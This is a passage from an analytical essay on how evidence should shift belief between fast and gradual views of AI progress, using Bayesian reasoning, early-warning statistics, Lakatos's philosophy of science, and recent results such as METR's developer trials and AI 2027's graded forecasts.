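Here p is the chance of a break in the first year, n is the number of years without one, and v sets how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. With p at 10% and v at 1, five years without a break lower the chance of one in the sixth year to 6.7%. The same five years would lower the probability of the fast view only to 39%. This is a slightly smaller drop than if the fast view fixed the yearly chance at 10%, because the view includes slower versions in which five years without a break are more likely.

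The fast view can still be refuted. AI 2027 predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years. If the fast view gave that range a 90% probability, ten years without recursive self-improvement would lower someone's confidence in the fast view from 50% to 9%.

### Waiting after full automation

Years without a break should be stronger evidence against the fast view once AI does all the research, since the remaining human work can no longer explain them. Even then, a break could take a long time to come. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a model in which AI has fully automated research and separate improvements arrive at random times, more often as AI gets better. Growth in the model eventually explodes if r = λ/β exceeds 1, where λ is the returns to research labour and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

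Li and colleagues chose a range of values for r that matches one published estimate, which put the probability of explosive growth at 74%. Using a version of the model without the random timing, they found that if r is above 1, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. The long waits come from values of r barely above 1.

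Five years without an explosion would lower the probability that r exceeds 1 from 74% to about 30%, and five more would lower it only to about 18%. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and do not forecast AI development. They also assume that r stays constant and that computing power never limits research.

### Why a break would count for more

If a clear break has a 10% chance each year under the fast view and a 0.1% chance under the gradual view, seeing one would favor the fast view by a likelihood ratio of 100. That would raise someone's confidence in the fast view from 50% to 99%. It would take about 44 quiet years to lower it from 50% to 1%. A short run of quiet years could be equally strong evidence against the fast view only if that view had concentrated its probability of a break on those years.

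This asymmetry doesn't favour the fast view. Before the year begins, the person should expect about a 5% chance of moving up by 49 percentage points and a 95% chance of moving down by 2.6, so the expected change is zero. Someone who never moves down in quiet years isn't justified in moving up by the full 49 points when a break comes.

A break also has to be clear to count as strong evidence. Suppose observers would wrongly report a break in 5% of the years without one, perhaps because a new set of test tasks made progress look faster. The likelihood ratio of such a report would then be only about 2.8, enough to raise someone's probability of an abrupt future from 50% to 74%. METR's finding that the pace of progress doubled at Anthropic is an example of how hard a break can be to classify. Chan and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for something much larger, in which AI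 compresses years of advances into months or less. By their definition, 2026 was a year without a break, but someone with a lower standard could call it the start of one.

A year can also look quiet from outside even if acceleration has already started inside AI laboratories, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. If outsiders could not see half of all breaks during their first year, a year that looked quiet would lower the probability of the fast view from 50% to 49%, instead of to 47%.

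### Critical slowing down

Waiting would be less risky if a coming threshold gave some warning, as thresholds do in many natural systems. A marble in a slowly flattening bowl illustrates this. As the bowl flattens, the marble takes longer to roll back to the middle after each knock, so the next knock often comes while it is still off centre and can push it further out. Eventually the bowl is so flat that a small knock sends the marble over the edge.

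This loss of stability is called critical slowing down. In 2009 Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explained how to detect it without disturbing the system on purpose. They described a system that random shocks keep pushing away from its equilibrium:

next deviation = a × present deviation + new shock

variance of the deviations = variance of the shocks / (1 − a²)

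Here *a* is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one time step. When *a* is 0.5, the system recovers quickly and its variance is 1.3 times that of the shocks. At 0.9 the variance is 5.3 times as large, and at 0.99 it is 50 times as large. Successive measurements also become more alike as *a* approaches 1, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. An observer can look for rising variance and autocorrelation without knowing in detail how the system works.

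The signals appear in real data. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, in which autocorrelation rose before every one. The variance of electrical activity in the brain can also rise minutes before an epileptic seizure. But Scheffer and colleagues explain that a sudden change may come without warning, because a rare shock may push a system over a threshold it wasn't approaching, or outside conditions may change too quickly for the signals to appear. Even a real signal shows only that a threshold is closer, not when the system will cross it.

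### Missed transitions and false alarms

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often such warnings fail. They fitted two models, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a transition, to data from a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an Antarctic ice core. They then generated 500 artificial series from each fitted model and compared the usual test, which looks for rising variance, with a test of which model fits better. The table shows the share of approaching transitions that each test detected when it gave false alarms for 5% of stable systems.

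| Data | Points in the series | Rising variance | Comparison of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

For the water fleas, a warning from rising variance was as likely in a stable system as in one approaching a transition, so it could not help tell the two apart. That is a likelihood ratio of 1. The better test had a ratio of about 7 for the water fleas and 12 for the simulated population. Using rising variance to catch 90% of transitions would have caused false alarms in 49% to 93% of the stable systems. These results are a best case, because the artificial data met the assumptions behind the tests.

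Studying past collapses can make warning signals look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes simulations of populations in constant conditions, with no approaching threshold. Some collapsed anyway after a run of bad luck. In the 266 that did, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise beforehand, because the run of bad luck itself looked like a warning. Someone who looks for early signs only in technologies that later took off could make the same mistake. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals even though they have no critical transitions.

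### Whether AI progress meets the assumptions

Critical slowing down could warn of an AI takeoff only if AI progress stayed near some equilibrium and returned to it after disturbances, and if a slow change weakened that tendency until it disappeared. The disturbances would also have to stay roughly the same size, and measurements would have to be frequent enough to follow each recovery. Nobody has established any of this for AI. Capability has no obvious equilibrium, although its growth rate might have one. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes at least three other kinds of sudden transition, each with its own relationship to these signals. The AI data series is also short. Ge and colleagues had only 15 leading AI systems for 2019 to 2025, fewer points than in the water flea series.

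Even a real threshold in AI research need not produce the signals. In the growth model that Ord uses, suppose research labour grows at a rate n for reasons unrelated to AI, and by a further φ% whenever AI capability rises by 1%. As long as λφ is below β, progress settles at:

steady growth rate = λn / (β − λφ)

The steady growth rate rises without limit as λφ approaches β, and beyond that point growth keeps accelerating. But after a small disturbance, growth returns to its steady rate at a rate of λn, however close the threshold is. If λ and β are 1 and n is 50% a year, capability doubles every 17 months when φ is 0, every 8 months when φ is 0.5, and in less than 2 months when φ is 0.9. A disturbance takes 17 months to fade by half in all three cases. In this model, growth therefore speeds up visibly as the threshold nears, but there is no critical slowing down, so the absence of a rise in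 autocorrelation is not evidence that the threshold is far away.

### Precursors that a model predicts

A precursor of this kind is different from a generic statistical warning. It follows from a specific account of how the acceleration works, so it is useful only if that account is roughly right. Li and colleagues calculated how early an observer could detect one such precursor, the growing frequency of improvements. Their observer sees every improvement as it arrives and has to decide, with at most a 5% chance of error either way, whether progress is steady or accelerating. The number of improvements needed is roughly:

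3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of later ones. If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs about four times as many improvements, but each arrives sooner and less of the explosion has passed. The next table uses central estimates of λ and β and a starting doubling time of about 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to detection | Average time left |
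|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| A doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Many small improvements give far more warning than a few large ones. Real observers would do worse than the table suggests, because the observer in the table knows both the original pace and the exact acceleration to look for. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that an observer who didn't know the original pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If each improvement is a doubling, that would leave about two weeks of warning.

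Better forecasts of the date would help only up to a point. If each improvement doubles capability, the uncertainty about the remaining time is always about 37% of that time, even when every parameter is known. A government that needed 12 months to prepare and wanted a 95% chance of finishing in time would have to start while a doubling still took at least 5.6 months on average. In the example, a doubling takes 4.5 months at the outset, so even a government that started then would have less than a 95% chance.

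The precursors that matter are mostly hidden inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want companies to report what share of research contributions AI produces and how fast algorithms are improving. Ord would also have them report how long each round of research takes, especially for a model's main training and for reinforcement learning. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Most of the available data come from capability benchmarks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that these may not reflect how much real research AI does.

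Data on how much of AI research AI does would also make years without a break more informative. Suppose that, on the fast view, a break has a 2% chance of happening in a year when AI does a quarter of the research, and a 60% chance in a year when it does nearly all of it. Someone who starts out giving the fast view a 50% chance of being right would lower that to 49% after a year of the first kind without a break, but to 29% after one of the second kind. An outside observer who doesn't know how much of the research AI does can't tell which kind of year it was.

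## How extra assumptions let both views absorb the same result

A supporter of the abrupt view can explain a year without a sudden jump by assuming that AI did too little of the research that year to cause one. A supporter of the gradual view can explain an astonishing test score by assuming that the test has little to do with real work. Either explanation may well be right. But if both sides can always find such an explanation, no result will count against either view.

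### What a failed prediction refutes

A general view rarely predicts anything by itself. Suppose someone holds the fast view, expects firms to adopt useful AI quickly, and assumes that an AI system with expert scores on coding tests can do a programmer's whole job. They predict that software companies will replace many programmers within two years of the first such scores. Suppose AI then gets those scores, but two years later nearly all the programmers still have their jobs.

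At least one of the beliefs behind the prediction is false, but we can't work out which by logic alone. The fast view may be wrong, or the tests may miss most of what programmers do, or both. The prediction also depended on less obvious assumptions, for example that no law or contract stopped companies from replacing people. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, and call the extra assumptions auxiliary hypotheses.

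Supporters of the gradual view can defend it in the same way. If companies had replaced half of their programmers, supporters could have kept the view and dropped the assumption that software companies reorganise as slowly as factories once did. Gershman (2019) argues that this kind of resistance to contrary evidence can be rational, though psychologists often treat it as a flaw in human reasoning.

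### How Bayes' rule divides the blame

Suppose the person in the example gives the fast view a probability of 70% and the assumption about tests 50%, and treats the two as independent. If both are true, AI can't get expert scores while companies replace few programmers. In each of the other three cases, that result has a probability of 80%.

| Fast view | Tests measure the whole job | Probability beforehand | Probability of the result | Product |
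|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| True | False | 35% | 80% | 28% |
| False | True | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| False | False | 15% | 80% | 12% |

The products add up to 52%. The fast view therefore falls from 70% to 28/52, or 54%, and the assumption about tests falls further, from 50% to 12/52, or 23%.

When the last three rows give the result the same probability, as here, the answer follows from a formula that the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed in 2001. If v is the probability of the view and a is the probability of an independent auxiliary, then:

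new probability of the view = v × (1 − a) / (1 − v × a)

The formula assumes the result shows only that the two beliefs can't both be true. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this simplification is much stronger than it looks. A small change to the example supports them. Suppose even people who reject the fast view would have expected companies to replace programmers if AI could do the whole job, so that the third row has a probability of 10% instead of 80%. The fast view then falls only to 67%, while the assumption about tests falls to 4%.

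The division of blame therefore depends heavily on how well rival views explain the result. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) showed this with an episode from astronomy that Dorling had first analysed in 1979. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained why the Moon was slowly speeding up. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

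Dorling estimated that a typical astronomer had given Newton's theory a probability of 90% and the assumption about friction 60%. Among Newton's serious rivals, theories that didn't have the same trouble explaining the Moon's motion held only about 2% of the combined probability. With these numbers, confidence in Newton's theory falls from 90% to 89.7%, and confidence in the assumption falls from 60% to 0.3%. The assumption loses more even if it starts out more probable than the theory. If Newton's theory starts at 60% and the assumption at 90%, they end at 56% and 7%.

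Dorling argued that the social sciences are usually different because plausible rivals can easily explain a failed prediction. Marx predicted that workers would get poorer under capitalism, while most rival theories expected living standards to rise, so the rise counted heavily against Marx. The dispute over AI looks more like the dispute over Marx's prediction. The gradual view has a simple explanation for why companies keep their programmers, so supporters of the fast view can't blame only the tests. Similarly, if a company replaced most of its researchers within a year, the fast view would easily explain it, and supporters of the gradual view would have to lose some confidence.

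When a supporter gives up an auxiliary assumption to explain a result, that result still counts against their view, but later results of the same kind don't. In the example, anyone who still holds the fast view after the result must believe that the tests don't measure the whole job. If the next AI system scores even higher and companies again keep their programmers, that outcome has a probability of 80% under both views, so the likelihood ratio is 1. But the supporter can't return to the old assumption when it becomes convenient. If expert scores don't mean that AI can do a programmer's job, a new record isn't a sign that AI is about to take over AI research either.

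How much confidence someone loses also depends on how much they trusted the auxiliary assumption beforehand. If they had given the assumption about tests only a 20% chance of being true, their confidence would have fallen from 70% to 65%, not to 54%. After a failure, people can be tempted to decide that they never trusted the tests much.

Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that these calculations don't establish which hypothesis scientists ought to blame, and that scientists often solve the problem by testing the auxiliary separately. Hartmann (2024) defends Bayesian methods but doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose views it was meant to support. Mayo's criticism is fair when the starting probabilities are guesses, as the 70% and 50% are here. Her alternative is also practical. For example, Naam's comparison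 of METR's time horizons with AI companies' own data on real use bears on whether tests measure real work, and we can judge it without first deciding between the two views.

### Lakatos's test

Lakatos wanted to distinguish reasonable revisions from excuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he thought scientists work within research programmes. Each has a hard core of central claims, which its supporters don't give up easily, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they change when a prediction fails. Lakatos had no objection to such changes, but he asked what they led to.

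In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) calls a series of revisions progressive if each one predicts something new and some of these predictions come true. Otherwise the series is degenerating, as when each revision only accounts for the latest failure. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They used this assumption to work out where to look, and found Neptune. Marxists explained rising living standards with a theory of imperialism, which Lakatos thought they had invented after the event to protect their view.

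A prediction counts as new only if it doesn't already follow from rival programmes or conventional wisdom. So neither camp in the AI dispute gains support by correctly predicting that more firms will use AI next year. The same follows from Bayes' rule, because a prediction that everyone shares has a likelihood ratio near 1. Precise predictions provide more support when they are correct. By Dorling's figures, if Laplace's calculation had been right, the evidence would have favoured Newton's theory by a factor of about 20, because the theory's prediction would have matched the observed effect to within 10%.

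The table lists the main auxiliaries on each side and a prediction that could make each one more than an excuse.

| View | Auxiliary | Result it can explain | Prediction that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Benchmarks lack validity | AI matches experts on a test | AI with perfect scores fails at similar tasks in real jobs |
| Gradual | Diffusion is slow | AI use spreads quickly without large economic effects | Productivity rises mainly in firms that have reorganised, years after they first bought AI |
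| Gradual | Reliability lags capability | AI completes a project that takes people weeks | Firms automate work with cheap mistakes long before equally difficult work with costly ones |
| Fast | AI has not reached the threshold | AI does much of a company's research, but progress speeds up only a little | Progress speeds up sharply once the automated share passes a stated level |
| Fast | The best systems are unreleased | Public AI hardly improves for a year | Inspectors or later releases show that companies had much better systems that year |
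| Fast | Measurements understate uplift | A study finds that AI helps engineers only a little | A study without the suspected bias finds a much larger effect |
| Fast | Dates slip | A milestone doesn't arrive on time | An earlier milestone arrives by a stated date |

Some of these assumptions are easier to defend than others. METR thought that its uplift study was biased downwards and gave a specific reason, so a better study could soon test that assumption. The fast view's assumption that progress will take off past some threshold is harder to defend. Its supporters can be proved wrong if they name the threshold, such as AI doing 90% of the research, but not if they say only that it is higher than wherever we are now.

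A forecast is suspicious if its date moves a year later every year. But a forecaster may have a good reason for the change, such as a new measurement, and the revised model may make another prediction that people can check sooner. The AI 2027 forecast has moved later, but that alone doesn't make the fast view degenerate.

The gradual view's claim about slow diffusion is unusual because it is close to the view's hard core, so supporters can't give it up and keep the view. They can still adjust how slow diffusion is and in which industries. A delay of 5 years in software and 40 in medicine would be a real prediction if they committed to it in advance. Their claim about reliability is hard to test soon, because AI 2027 also predicts that AI will be unreliable for some years.

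Needing several extra assumptions at once to explain a result makes that result less probable under a view. Suppose the fast view can explain a disappointing few years only if all three of these hold: AI has not reached the threshold, the best systems are unreleased, and the measurements understate uplift. If the three are independent and each has a probability of 50%, those years have a probability of at most 12.5% under the fast view. If they have a probability of 50% under a rival view without extra assumptions, observing them would shift the odds toward the rival by a factor of at least 4.

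### Why the verdict may come late

Anyone can check at once whether a revision predicts something new, but finding out whether the prediction is true can take, as Lakatos acknowledged, "an indefinite time". Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should seem to shift as the Earth moves around the Sun. He published the theory in 1543, but telescopes could not detect this until 1838. Until then, his supporters could say, correctly, that the shift was too small to see.

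The same kind of revision can succeed in one case and fail in another. An unseen planet explained the path of Uranus. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and another unseen body was an equally sensible explanation, but none existed. Astronomers still kept Newton's theory for decades, until Einstein's theory explained the discrepancy. Lakatos concluded that we can recognise crucial evidence against a theory only with hindsight, when a better theory has replaced it. A degenerating programme can also recover, so his test never gives a final date for abandoning one.

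If supporters of the fast view revise it to predict a sharp acceleration once AI does 95% of the research, that prediction can be confirmed only when the acceleration starts, which would be too late for governments to prepare. Revisions that also make a prediction that can be checked earlier are therefore more useful, even if they are no more likely to be right.

### When the same data drive people apart

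Bayesian reasoners can also move in opposite directions after seeing the same result. When two people with opposing beliefs both become more confident, psychologists call this belief polarisation. Many psychologists regarded it as irrational, but *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that it can follow from ordinary probability theory.

Two people who agree on how probable the data are under each hypothesis have the same likelihood ratio, so their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions when the meaning of the data depends on a third fact they disagree about. In one of Jern and colleagues' examples, two people see an unfinished chess game and agree that White is winning. One thinks Smith is playing White and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

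Here is an invented example for AI. Public AI systems hardly improve for a year, and two people disagree about whether companies would keep secret any system that greatly speeds up their own research. They agree on these probabilities for the quiet year:

- 60% if the fast view is true and companies would keep such systems secret, since a breakthrough could be hidden
- 10% if the fast view is true and companies would release them
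- 30% if the gradual view is true, whatever companies would do, since no such systems exist yet

Anna puts the probability of the fast view at 70% and of secrecy at 80%. For her, the probability of a quiet year is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%, under the fast view and 30% under the gradual view. After seeing a quiet year, she raises her probability for the fast view from 70% to 80%. Ben starts with 30% for the fast view and 20% for secrecy. For him, a quiet year has only a 20% probability under the fast view, so he lowers his probability for that view from 30% to 22%. They began 40 percentage points apart and are now 57 points apart after seeing the same year, although neither has made a mistake.

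If Anna and Ben had then learned for certain that companies keep such systems secret, the likelihood ratio for the quiet year would have been 2 for both of them, and both would have moved towards the fast view, Anna to 82% and Ben to 46%. If they had learned that companies release everything, both would have moved away from it, to 44% and 13%. In either case they would have ended up closer together than they started. Evidence about the auxiliary assumption can therefore do more to settle the dispute than another year of public test scores.

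Such cases are not rare in theory. Jern and colleagues used randomly chosen probabilities to simulate situations where a third fact could affect what the data meant, and the two reasoners moved apart in about 5% to 12% of them. They also gave 417 people a chart showing how common four invented diseases were, followed by two contradictory test results. In one version, the chart gave participants a good reason to dismiss one result and become more confident in their first diagnosis. When they also had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control group. Many participants still didn't respond as Bayes' rule requires, so the experiment shows only that people sometimes polarise for good reasons.

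### How motivated reasoning differs

In motivated reasoning, people interpret evidence to favour a conclusion they want to be true. From outside, it can look just like Anna's reasoning. A result that conflicts with much of what we know really is more likely to be a mistake, so judging unwelcome evidence more harshly doesn't prove that someone's reasoning is motivated. But the evidence should still count for something, and people who dismiss a result as probably wrong and then ignore it completely will become too confident.

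A better way to detect this absorption is to ask how the opposite result would have changed people's estimates. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* studies polarisation using the rule that a consistent person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they might move to, so they can't expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction.

Anna must follow the same rule. She gave the quiet year a 44% chance, and it would raise her confidence in the fast view from 70% to 80%. If public AI had instead improved a lot, her confidence would have had to fall to 62.5%. Many supporters of the fast view would probably deny that rapid public progress counts against it. If they also treated a quiet year as a sign of secret breakthroughs, they would become more confident whatever happened. Jern and colleagues call this "inevitable belief reinforcement", and no consistent set of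 probabilities allows it. Supporters of the gradual view would make the same mistake if they took weak AI systems as proof of a plateau and strong ones as proof that capabilities don't matter.

Dorst thinks much real polarisation breaks the rule, because people can often predict how their opinions will change. A moderate student who moves to a liberal university in a liberal city can expect to become more liberal. Someone about to join an AI company or an economics department may be able to predict a similar shift between the fast and gradual views. Dorst thinks such people can still be rational, because the rule can fail for people who are reasonably unsure what the evidence supports. They can at least write down, before the year begins, which results would raise their confidence and which would lower it.

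## Recent results that both camps have claimed

Supporters of both views rarely write down in advance how they would react to a result, but they have published enough that we can compare what they said before and after some recent results. We can then apply Lakatos's test to both camps by asking whether an interpretation of a result led to a new prediction or only explained what had just happened.

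### Developers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 to test whether AI helps experienced programmers. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

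Few people had expected this result. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economics experts had forecast a cut of 39% and machine learning experts a cut of 38%. Even after finishing the tasks, the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues warned that the result didn't show that AI was useless in other settings or that later systems wouldn't speed up the same people. METR (2025) was especially worried that people would overgeneralise because its own research had just shown AI completing tasks that take people an hour or two.

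Neither view implies that AI would slow experts down. The trial fits the gradual view's claim that benchmarks overstate real usefulness, but this reading is an inference from the view. The trial came out after the AI 2027 scenario, and the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, acknowledged that its estimate of coding uplift in early 2025 had been too high. It still expected uplift to grow quickly from the lower starting point.

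METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks from the study. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

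Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, so it saves 27% overall. If the developer submits only the first six to a trial, the trial would measure a saving of 5%.

Other estimates don't settle the size of the effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the follow-up and discusses an overall speedup of 6%, which rises to 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. The first trial may have had the same selection problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant wrote that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

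METR has proposed ways to check whether the follow-up understated uplift, including shorter experiments with higher pay and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. The AI 2027 team's reading also led to a prediction that uplift would be about 6 by August 2027. This follows from Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026, which put uplift at 2 and had its excess over 1 doubling every five months. If a well-designed trial found an uplift of 1.5 in August 2027, it would be hard to attribute the shortfall to the starting level again.

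### How AI 2027 has scored

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that events were moving about 65% as fast overall as in the scenario. The table shows some of the results.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
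| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the measures are combined. The predictions were averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 were about computing power. Averaging them directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The score for time horizons was 104% when compared with a central run of the team's 2025 model, and 66% when compared with the graph the team had originally published, which contained an error.

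In August 2026 the team raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of this increase was real, since AI companies' revenue had overtaken the scenario's projection. But the team had also dropped older predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which progress had been slow. The increase therefore doesn't by itself show that AI progress had sped up.

Uplift was far behind in both grades. In February it scored only 17%, which the newsletter Second Thoughts considered more important than the overall figure because the scenario's takeoff depends on AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo replied there that uplift had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower level. As an invented example, suppose the team expected uplift to rise from 1.3 to 1.6, and it actually rose from 1.05 to 1.35. Uplift grew by the expected 0.3, but measured from the assumed starting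 point of 1.3, it covered only 0.05 of that, or 17%. The arithmetic supports Kokotajlo's reply, but the team still misjudged the starting level of the quantity that matters most to its forecast.

Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 would be only weak evidence that AI 2027 is right about a takeoff in 2027. One commenter on Second Thoughts described the scenario as a fairly ordinary story until early 2027 and an explosive one after that, and pointed out that the first doesn't imply the second. Other forecasters made some of the same errors as AI 2027. In a survey that the AI Futures Project ran with AI Digest and Epoch AI, participants predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They did worse than AI 2027 on revenue, underestimating the companies' total by about half. The revenue result favours the AI 2027 team as forecasters, but someone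 could expect high revenue without expecting an intelligence explosion.

Two of the scenario's markers for the end of 2026 can already be compared with events. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in a securities filing of November 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion. The scenario's pace also implied that AI would have a time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at an 80% success rate. The longest horizon METR had measured as of November was 27 hours, at a less demanding 50% success rate. Public AI systems are therefore well behind the scenario on the more technical measure. Supporters who attribute the gap to unreleased systems or unusually hard tasks would need separate evidence.

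Nobody can grade the gradual view in the same way, because Narayanan and Kapoor have published no comparable scenario. Their short-term forecast that 2027 will look much like 2025 is harder to score, and a lack of recorded misses shouldn't count in their favour. The AI 2027 team took a larger risk and published both its good and bad results.

### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030. Seven months of that shift could come from the passage of time alone, because someone who gives an event the same chance every year always has a median the same distance ahead. The remaining 17 months required new evidence or a better model. METR's trial and slow progress on coding benchmarks would both be reasons for a later date.

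The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported a move back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was newer data from METR, which led both forecasters to lower their estimates of the present doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. They also mentioned the growing use of coding agents, and gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation.

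Kokotajlo relied more on judgment when he cut the required time horizon from three years to one. He made the cut because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. It removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each would bring the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total shift.

These revisions look mostly like ordinary updating. The team published its reasons and moved its forecast in both directions, whereas someone protecting a conclusion might find reasons to move it in only one. A forecast that shifts by a year and a half within a few months should still come with a very wide range of dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland see the same data and work on the same model, yet their medians were still about two years apart after the update.

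By August 2026 the team's forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. The team also clarified that it was now forecasting what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible, without, for example, a government slowdown. Only some members had assumed this before, so the older and newer dates are not perfectly comparable. The condition could also excuse a missed date, but because the team stated it beforehand, others can check whether anyone slowed AI development, and by how much.

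### Famous problems in mathematics

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Fortune (2026) reported this in a July article on how AI had also resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, took 88 hours to show that the equations can "blow up".

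The proof relied on an outside force acting on the fluid. Scientific American explained that the proof solves the prize problem as written, but not the version many experts had in mind. That objection became much less important in November, when the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof without an outside force. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the September result is weaker evidence that AI can find such an approach on its own.

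The joint statement shows that neither camp had expected these successes. Someone who holds the fast view can still cite them as proof that AI can do research at the highest level, and infer that it may soon do the same in AI research. This reading, too, is an inference and not a quotation from the AI 2027 team. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who belongs to neither team, comes close to it in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have accepted a solution to a Millennium Prize problem as a sign that it was time to panic, and he criticises people who name a new test each time AI passes the last one.

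That criticism is fair against anyone who had named such a test, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor less well. In August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes announcement, their newsletter AI as Normal Technology argued that AI agents were making progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, while AI research is often more open-ended. Researchers may not know at once whether an idea has worked, and may have to backtrack or try something unconventional.

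In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers and had the papers' own authors grade the results. Narayanan and Kapoor titled their essay on the study *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two papers is a very small sample, and graders who have already answered a question may prefer answers that resemble their own.

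Making many attempts at a problem is more useful when the results are easy to check. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. With 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and a proof-checking program can find any that do. Without an easy way to check, a success would be lost among thousands of failures. An AI company that tried 10,000 research ideas might have to pay for a large experiment to test each one.

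Only part of the work in mathematics is easy to check. A program can verify a finished proof, but a mathematician halfway through one has to judge which unfinished idea is worth another week. AI agents that solve a famous problem probably have some of this judgment, unless they succeeded mainly by making many attempts. The results are therefore some evidence for the fast view's claim about research ability, though much weaker evidence than a similar success in open-ended AI research would be.

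Results like OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes problem are hardly any evidence about how fast AI will change the economy. Five days before OpenAI announced its result, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that the problem was not important for its direct physical applications, because engineers already simulate fluids and know the limits of their methods. Kovac (2026) similarly reported that practical uses may be years away, if they ever come.

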